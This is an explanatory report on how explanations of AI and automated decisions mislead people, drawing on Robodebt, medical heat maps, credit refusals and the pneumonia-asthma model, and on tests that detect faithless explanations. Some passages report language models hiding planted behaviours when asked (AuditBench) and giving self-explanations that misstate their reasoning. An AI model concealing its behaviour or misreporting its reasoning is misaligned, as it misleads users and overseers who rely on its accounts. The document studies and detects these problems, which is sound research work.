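Under Robodebt, officials accepted the wrong explanation that income mismatches were mostly undeclared earnings. Software applied that explanation, and people received demands for money they did not owe. In most of the other six cases, the wrong explanation did not get that far.

| Case | Where the error entered | Who relied on it, or might | Harm |
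|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps on X-rays | Some methods draw maps that barely depend on the model; clinicians also followed bad advice when the map showed the fault | Hospital clinicians | Shown in an experiment |
| Reasons for refusing credit | The lender's choice of reason, comparison group or method | Refused applicants | Feared |
| Language models' accounts | The model's text left out something that influenced the answer | Users, and developers looking for misbehaviour | Small effects in experiments, none convincing alone |
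| Labels for internal features | Researchers named a feature after its strongest examples in one collection | Researchers and developers | Feared |
| Maps of the income gap | The method assumed the least movement, in units the analyst chose | Policymakers | Feared |
| Gaps in death rates and accuracy | Readers took an overall gap, or one way of dividing it, as the cause | Health officials and engineers | Feared |
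| Robodebt | The department treated an annual average as fortnightly income | The department, ministers and many recipients | Observed |

Even in the heat-map experiment, the harm came from the biased model's predictions rather than the explanations, which failed to prevent most of it. In Robodebt, the explanation was essential to the harm, because the department had no debt to demand unless it read the average as undeclared income.

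Robodebt's explanation also became a rule. Officials had to accept it only once, when they designed the scheme, and the software then applied it to every file, whether or not anyone believed it was true of that person. A doctor, by contrast, sees a new heat map with each patient and can reject any one of the maps.

The four "feared" entries do not show that such errors are harmless. Robodebt is well documented because a royal commission examined Cabinet papers and questioned officials. An applicant who receives the wrong reason for a refusal usually has no way of finding out that it is wrong, so there is little record of any harm.

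### What readers add to an explanation

A reader can get a false belief from an explanation that contains no false statement. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how often this happens. They used two models simple enough to explain with complete accuracy, a logistic regression and a decision tree, which predicted a person's risk of disease from facts such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). The 200 participants were British adults recruited online, and 79% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four explanations of one of the models:

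- a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall
- a plot of how one person's prediction would change if two inputs changed
- a counterfactual, which stated a small change that would reverse one person's prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree diagram.

The study presented each explanation as being about a different disease and person, so that participants could not combine what they learned. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. The bar chart, for example, showed how much each input mattered but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. "Cannot infer" was therefore the correct answer to the statement that raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk.

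| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Recognised what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients. All three are below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers.

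Reluctance to answer "cannot infer" at all may explain part of this. Participants chose it for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was right for four. By the estimates above, they chose it for slightly more than a quarter of the statements where it was right and just under a fifth of those where it was wrong. People may expect every quiz question to have an answer. But a letter refusing a loan doesn't include a "cannot infer" option, so people may have even less reason to consider it outside the experiment.

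Participants could not rely on their confidence to detect the error. For the importance chart and the model itself, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. For the other two explanations, the difference was not significant.

Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more likely to mislead, but their evidence for this is weaker. The model itself was among the hardest explanations to understand, yet participants read too much into it about as often as into the two easiest. They did so significantly less often only with the counterfactual.

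The gap matters for refusal letters because Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. An applicant who is told that "length of employment" was a reason has to guess how much longer they needed to have been in the job, and whether that alone would have been enough.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

People also mistake an accurate explanation of a model for an explanation of the world. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, and that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble distinguishing them.

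*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat low-risk patients at home. One of their systems learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

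Patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. But a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know what would happen without that treatment. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the project needed each patient's risk if everyone received the same quality of care, but the records reflected the care that patients actually got.

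Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die after intensive care, that 11% of all patients die, and that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if doctors sent them home. Then

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, care as given})=5\%,\qquad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home})=20\%$$

A model trained on the records learns the 5% death rate of asthmatic patients who received intensive care. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home, where their risk of death is four times as high. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients among them also went to intensive care and mostly survived.

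The researchers noticed the rule before any clinical trial, so it harmed nobody. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern, though nobody could see it by inspecting them. The researchers knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially intensive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home.

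Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model that is accurate but still readable. It calculates a risk score by adding up separate terms:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one input changes the score, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for one of ten selected pairs of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve. The asthma curve again lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it.

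Removing asthma's effect from the model only partly fixes the problem. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) makes the same edit with a tool for changing such models and calls it conservative, because one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk. In the invented example, a model that ignored asthma would give an otherwise typical asthmatic patient a risk of about 11%, still well below 20%.

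The doctors also have to notice that a curve is wrong. The model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care again explains this. Doctors notice such results because they are surprising, but they would probably miss a curve distorted in the direction they expect. The predicted risk jumps at around age 67, and the paper suggests retirement and a change of health insurance as a possible reason. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally, and that some curves would change if other inputs were added or removed.

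### Explanations that only meet a requirement

Rules that require an explanation usually require a document, which an organisation can produce without revealing the real reason. Martens and colleagues call the result an "illusion of accountability".

Outsiders have difficulty noticing when a refusal letter gives the wrong reason. The applicant knows their own finances but can't see the model. A regulator can ask for the model, but it first needs a reason to doubt the letter, and the CFPB has cut back its enforcement. The lender's own staff are best placed to catch the mistake because they have both the letter and the model, but the lender has little to gain from finding mistakes that nobody outside can see. An organisation can also mislead people deliberately, by giving them whichever of several accurate explanations suits it best.

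An outside check may not help if the checker accepts the assumption that needs checking, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman did with Robodebt's averaging.

Robodebt also put the duty to explain on recipients, who had the least power. They were allowed to account for the mismatch before the department raised a debt, so the procedure looked fair on paper, but many never had a real chance to answer.

It is less clear how common such empty compliance is. Martens and colleagues use invented examples and call for research on how often each problem occurs and how serious it is. The CFPB's example of a lender that cites "income insufficient" when the real reason was the applicant's profession is also hypothetical. These examples show what could happen under a duty to explain, but not that many lenders comply this way.

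### How caveats disappear

Decision-makers often read a summary of a summary. A result such as "87% explained" fits into one sentence, but the columns and units it depends on take longer to describe and are easy to leave out.

The February 2015 memo on Robodebt warned that the plan would need legislation, but the proposal that reached Cabinet in March omitted this warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official intentionally misled the people preparing the proposal.

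Caveats can also disappear when nobody has a motive to remove them, as retellings of the asthma story show. Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma "usually" went directly to intensive care. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a review of methods, says that all of them received aggressive care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* calls the extra care the "likely cause" and reports that this explanation came from conversations with physicians. *Interpretability, Then What?* says only that the extra care could be the reason. The standard warning about plausible explanations relies on a plausible explanation itself, which some accounts present with more certainty than others.

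The abstract and results of the study by Xuan and colleagues differ in a similar way. The abstract calls easily understood explanations "exceptionally susceptible" to misinterpretation, but participants did not misread them significantly more often than they misread the model itself. A designer who read only the abstract might replace a simple chart with the full equation and expect fewer misunderstandings.

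These examples come from a few documents, so they do not show how often caveats are lost between an analyst and an official, or how often reading them would have changed the official's decision. Researchers could test whether caveats affect decisions by giving officials the same finding with and without its caveat and comparing what they decide.

### Does having to explain a policy help?

If people support policies because they overestimate how well they understand them, asking them to explain the policies might make them more cautious. To test this, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. The participants then explained in detail how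 two of the policies work and rated their understanding of those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

Their opinions also became more moderate. The researchers measured extremity as the distance between a person's position and the middle of the scale, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some people might have toned down their answers because a poor explanation embarrassed them, so the other 111 gave their positions only afterwards. They averaged 1.19.

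A second experiment, with 112 people, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position. Only explaining made people's positions more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can draw reasons from values or hearsay, which require little knowledge, whereas explaining a mechanism forces them to confront what they don't know.

In a third experiment, 92 people could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

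The statistical evidence was not strong. The crucial result, from the second experiment, is that explaining changed positions more than listing reasons did. The paper reports this as significant ($p<0.05$), but its test statistic, $F(1,110)=3.90$, gives a p-value of about 0.051.

*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports two repeats of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and one of the third, with 343. Crawford and Ruscio registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose an analysis after seeing the data. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining the policies, but their positions were no more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant.

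Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) reached the same conclusion in another replication, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. In FORRT's database of replications, the entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists both attempts as failures to reproduce the original finding.

Both sets of results show that explaining a policy lowers people's confidence in their understanding of it. The larger, later samples give good reason to doubt that this also changes which policies they support. A government that required officials to write out how a policy works should therefore not expect them to abandon bad policies. But these experiments tested members of the public, whose explanations had no consequences. An official's written explanation could still be useful because other people could read it and object to a particular step.

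An objection only helps if someone acts on it. A policy adviser at Social Services identified the flaw in averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. It might have helped if the other officials had been more aware of what they didn't know, but the department went ahead even though it already employed people who understood the problem.

### What explanations catch

The asthma rule shows the value of explanations as well as their danger. *Interpretable machine learning* observes that if a hospital had used the model without interpreting it, asthmatic patients would have had lower priority for admission. Heat maps gave DeGrave and colleagues the idea of testing the side markers on COVID-19 films. Despite their warnings, Martens and colleagues consider explanations vital, partly because explanations can reveal faulty reasoning and help developers improve a model or its training data.

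Insisting on models that people can read may also do harm. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the neural network that the 1990s researchers rejected had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the logistic regression they chose. Hospitals relying on the regression might therefore have sent home some patients they would have admitted using the network.

The AUC does not reliably measure that loss, though. A model scores higher by accurately predicting deaths under the care that patients received, so learning that asthmatic patients tend to survive would improve its score. Some of the network's advantage could have come from the patterns that made it dangerous. The choice has also become less stark, because on the 14,199 patients in the 2015 study, the readable model scored 0.858, slightly higher than the less readable methods it was compared with, such as random forests (0.846).

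Explanations exposed these faults because they reached people who knew something missing from the model's data or who could run a test. Physicians knew how hospitals treated asthma, and DeGrave and colleagues could edit the X-rays. Robodebt's recipients knew when they had earned their money, which the department did not. But the debt notices did not explain the calculation, so most recipients could not see that they needed to dispute the dates.

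## Tests that detect misleading explanations

People who knew medicine noticed the asthma rule because it looked unreasonable. Developers often judge explanation methods the same way, preferring those whose explanations look reasonable. Judging by appearance cannot distinguish a true explanation from a convincing false one. Other tests can, though each misses some errors.

### The dispute over plausibility

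Researchers can score an explanation's plausibility by computer. For example, experts outline the tumour on a brain scan, and software measures how much of the explanation's heat map falls inside the outline. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that nobody should use such scores to choose or tune explainable AI (XAI) methods. It cites a review of papers that proposed new methods. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method numerically, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria.

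One objection is that the outline shows where a doctor would look, whereas an explanation should show what the model used. Another is that if a developer keeps the same model but switches to a method that produces more plausible explanations, the model's wrong predictions get more plausible explanations too. The paper calls these misleading explanations. Among 16 methods applied to brain-tumour models, those with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This follows largely from the definition, because the predictions stayed the same, but it suggests that the more plausible methods did not produce worse-looking explanations when the model was wrong.

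The paper also offers evidence that doctors follow plausible explanations. In an earlier study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded 25 scans with a model's help and rated from 0 to 10 how closely its heat map matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. But agreement could have raised the ratings instead, since a doctor who already agreed with the model would probably find its map closer to their own view. The paper adjusts for each scan's difficulty, but not for whether the doctor already agreed with the model.

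Its mathematical argument is stronger. Suppose a person accepts the model's answer with probability $p$, whether or not it is right, and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and the person's is $h$, together they achieve

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,h$$

This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the better of the two. To beat both, people have to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Let $t$ be the share of right answers they accept and $f$ the share of wrong ones, and assume that people are equally accurate on the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Their joint accuracy is then

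$$a\,t+h\,\bigl[1-a\,t-(1-a)\,f\bigr]$$

If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time, and the person accepts 70% of the model's answers whether or not they are right and otherwise uses their own, the final answers are right 80% of the time. Accuracy rises to 86.4% if the person accepts 90% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

The paper keeps a role for plausibility. If explanations of wrong answers look less reasonable than explanations of right ones, a reader can treat an odd explanation as a warning. The evidence for this difference is mixed. The paper cites one analysis of 16 methods in which plausibility correlated with the quality of the model's prediction at about 0.3 to 0.4, and another, on two medical tasks, that found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

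Even if people can only use explanations they understand, those explanations need not be plausible. In the paper's example, a model identifies a bee partly from the flower beneath it. A heat map over the petals is confusing by itself, but a caption naming the flower makes the model's mistake clear.

The case for keeping plausibility therefore depends on testing it after faithfulness. Once another test has shown that a method is faithful, an explanation that surprises the reader gives valuable information about the model. Before that, a high plausibility score shows only how persuasive the explanation will be, even if it is false.

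### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, researchers plant a cause in the data or the model, confirm that the model learned it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half the photographs of each animal had the watermark, which made it uninformative. The third had no watermarks. The table shows how well the resulting models told dogs from cats, measured by AUC.

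| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first model's score fell sharply when the watermark stopped being informative, so that model had relied on it. The second model's score hardly changed. Clark and colleagues then drew heat maps with five popular attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, and measured the share of importance that fell on the watermark. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for more than 45% of the variation in that share, while the watermark's role in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark for all three models, much as an edge detector would.

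A developer who saw only the first model's heat maps would correctly conclude that it relied on the watermark. The second model did not rely on the watermark, but the same maps would have led the developer to the same conclusion. Clark and colleagues apply this reasoning to a well-known success for heat maps, in which one of these methods highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The model may well have used that watermark, but the map was weak evidence that it did, because the method would probably have highlighted the watermark either way.

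The maps are still partly accurate, however. The third model was trained on images without watermarks, but its score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, so they did affect its outputs. The second model might need to detect the watermark to ignore it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes what determines the correct label from what influences the model's output. A watermark can influence the output without being evidence of a dog. The designer of a known-answer test has to decide which of these the explanation should identify.

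Researchers can plant causes in language models too. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, that it does not disclose when asked. Researchers need to check that each model really has its planted behaviour, because if it does not, an explanation that fails to find the behaviour may be right. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only seven showed their behaviour both on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

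Researchers can run the same kind of test on explanations of data shifts. *TRACE* (2026) proposes an explanation of why a model's error changes and tests it on artificial data that are less messy than real data and were shifted by known amounts. The rank correlation between its score and the true change in error was above 0.98 when the data formed simple round clusters, but the paper reports only that it was above 0.75 when they formed two interlocking crescents.

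The main weakness of known-answer tests is that real causes may be harder to isolate than the planted ones a method must find to pass. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), many of these tests avoid realistic correlations between relevant and irrelevant features, such as an object and its background. A method could then pass because no irrelevant feature was correlated closely enough with the planted cause to be mistaken for it.

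### Changing the supposed cause

An intervention test works on the model actually in use. The tester changes the factor that the explanation names, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a part $S$ of an input $x$ as

$$g=f(x)-f(x\setminus S)$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x\setminus S$ is the input with that part altered or removed.

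In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used interventions to test a popular remedy for shortcuts, which is to train a model until its heat maps highlight what people think it should use. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training images. After training, they measured the model's accuracy on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. This showed which of the two it could use, without relying on heat maps.

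Training the model to produce plausible heat maps raised the average share of importance placed on the clothing by as much as 14 percentage points. But it improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the researchers assigned the shortcut at random, so that it no longer predicted the clothing. A simpler method, which also trained the model on images with everything except the clothing removed, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This method worked best when the shortcut was a square or a background, which the researchers could cut away, and less well when it was a colour cast over the whole image. A developer who judged the two methods by their heat maps would have preferred the one that improved accuracy less.

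Interventions can also mislead. Removing part of a real photograph or record may create an input unlike anything the model has seen, and the output may change for that reason alone. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by using synthetic data designed to have removable parts. Removing one part at a time can also miss a cause when another part is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a missed payment in either of two records. If both records show one, deleting only one entry does not change the refusal, so each record gets an importance of zero. The tester has to delete both entries at once to see that they caused the refusal.

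A pass means that the named factor influences this model. Other factors may influence it too, and the explanation may not be true of the world. For example, the explanation that asthma lowers the pneumonia model's predicted risk would pass because it is true of that model, but this would not show that asthma lowers patients' actual risk.

Analysts can test an explanation of a data shift by reproducing the supposed change on older data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, do this to distinguish a changed population from a data fault. For example, if the incomes recorded by a bank start to fall, its applicants may be poorer, or a faulty connection may be entering zeros. Leest and colleagues apply both kinds of change to data with known outcomes and measure how the model performs. In experiments with simulated faults, treating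 population changes and data faults separately generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help. This advantage depends on the analyst having thought of the right fault.

### Forecasting with and without the explanation

If an explanation is informative about a model, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test this in four steps:

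1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar record from the same dataset, which differs in at most two facts.
3. A second model, the predictor, forecasts the first model's answer for the new record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers, and the researchers score both forecasts.

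They report the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, it adds 6 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

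The average obscures some bad explanations. All five predictors made the wrong forecast for about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

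Language models made all these forecasts, and people may use explanations differently, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also includes human participants. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases, but keeps the passage of text the same and changes the question about it. In all these designs, if accuracy falls from the first phase to the second, the explanation misled the predictor.

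Tools that do well in known-answer tests can still fail to help predict a model's natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues studied three tools for interpreting a language model's internal activations, including sparse autoencoders. All three had helped investigators uncover planted behaviours. An AI agent then had to predict whether changing a prompt would alter a behaviour that had arisen naturally. It did no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. They suggest that a planted behaviour often leaves a concept in the activations that is out of place in the conversation, whereas a natural one depends on something already in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. One tool's outputs included that link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

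The two papers also differ on whether models have special information about themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction. Both results could be correct, because writing an explanation and learning to predict one's own answers are different tasks.

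Prediction tests miss false explanations that lead to correct predictions. Claude falsely claimed that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but anyone who believed this would correctly predict its answers to most other simple sums. They would have predicted those answers without the explanation too, so the test would show no gain or harm from it. This matters mainly to people who want to change how the model works, not just predict its answers.

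### Do people decide better?

A faithful explanation can still fail to improve people's decisions, as with the clinicians who followed biased advice despite heat maps that showed its fault. In a decision test, researchers give some people only the model's output and others the output with an explanation, then compare their decisions, including in cases where the model is wrong. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), evaluations in which experts use attributions for their real tasks remain rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions.

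*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians at different career stages chose doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with the model's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. Each explanation listed the facts that had supposedly raised or lowered the dose. Three specialists set the reference doses.

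| | No AI | Model's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The explanations raised confidence significantly compared with the dose alone, but the improvement in accuracy could have been due to chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the clinicians saw the same cases under every condition, with the conditions in a fixed order and at least a week apart.

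The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases, which paired facts with the wrong effects, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

This suggests that clinicians respond to what an explanation contains and don't benefit merely from having one. Ten cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion. Even if all eight clinicians assessed every case, their 80 decisions concerned the same ten patients, so one unusual patient could noticeably change the result. The paper's text gives no significance test for the comparison. The score may also have fallen partly because clinicians became less confident, which is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation.

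The experiment also provides little evidence about plausible false explanations, because experts had checked that none of the shuffled ones matched a realistic clinical situation. The normal explanations may be plausible but false, because He and colleagues had adjusted the software until its explanations agreed with medical knowledge. For one patient, the original version treated a recent cut in insulin followed by higher blood glucose as a reason for a lower dose. The researchers called this an error and constrained the software to treat it as a reason for a higher dose. Medical knowledge can show that the original reasoning would be bad for the patient, but not that the model reasoned differently. If the model had lowered the dose for that reason, the adjustment hid a fault that the doctor needed to see.

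### More correct decisions, but a worse result

Decision tests usually report accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 53 | 60 + 47 = 107 (53.5%) |
| With explanations | 75 | 58 | 75 + 42 = 117 (58.5%) |

By this measure, explanations help. But the result changes if accepting a right answer gains one unit, accepting a wrong one loses four, and rejecting an answer has no effect. The 15 additional right answers then gain 15 units and the 5 additional wrong ones lose 20, a net loss of 5. The explanations are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer loses less than three times what accepting a right one gains.

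As in the used-car experiment, the result also depends on how often the model is right. If people accept answers at the same rates and a share $q$ of the answers are right, the explanations change the average result per answer by

$$0.15\,q-4\times0.05\,(1-q)$$

This is positive when $q$ is above about 57%.

The bigger problem is that people would do better to ignore this model altogether. Without explanations, they gain 60 and lose 212, for a total of −152. With explanations, the total is −157. Comparing only these two groups would not reveal the problem, so the test also needs a group without AI.

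### Which test would have caught each error

| Case | Test that would have caught the error | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps on X-rays | Plant a marker, or swap the markers on real films; the randomisation check also rules out some methods | Whether doctors reject bad advice when the map shows the fault |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Change only the stated reason and rerun the model, then do the same for factors the letter omits | Which comparison group the lender should use |
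| Language models' accounts | The hint test, or other changes to the prompt | Influences that nobody thinks to test |
| Labels for internal features | Use the label to predict the feature's activity on a different collection of texts | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Maps of the income gap | Apply the method to records that follow the same people over time; feasibility and robustness scores expose only some faults | What would raise anyone's income |
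| Gaps in death rates and accuracy | Compare similar people in both places; for models, also create a known shift | Causes missing from the data |
| Robodebt | Compare a random sample of debts with payslips | What people without surviving payslips owed |

The payslip check is a known-answer test that takes its answer from better records, so testers don't have to plant one. It also took the least effort of any test in the table relative to the harm it could have prevented.

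### What an agency could require

An agency that plans to rely on an explanation could ask its supplier or its own analysts for the following:

1. *A claim that a test could prove false.* "The model examines the lungs" is too vague. "Covering the lungs changes the output more than covering any other area of the same size" is specific enough to check.
2. *Known-answer results in similar conditions.* *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best in all the conditions it tested, and warns against choosing one by reputation. The evidence should include proof that the test model had learned the planted cause.
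3. *Interventions on a random sample of real cases.* These should change factors that the explanation omits as well as those it names. If 60 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest would fail the same test.
4. *A decision test with the intended users.* It should include wrong outputs and a group without AI, and the agency should set the cost of each kind of mistake before seeing the results.
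5. *A record of the analyst's choices.* This means the comparison group, columns, units and settings, along with any conditions in which the explanation failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a reporting checklist for attributions that could serve as a starting point.

Few uses justify all five requirements. A tool that sorts an office's emails might need only the first and third. Software that cuts benefits or recommends drug doses should also pass a decision test if staff can overrule it. If the software acts without staff review, as Robodebt's mostly did, the third requirement matters most because nobody checks the individual cases. The agency should draw the sample itself, since a supplier could choose cases it expects to pass.

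It should also decide beforehand which results would stop the project. Human Services kept averaging incomes despite the tribunal rulings against it.
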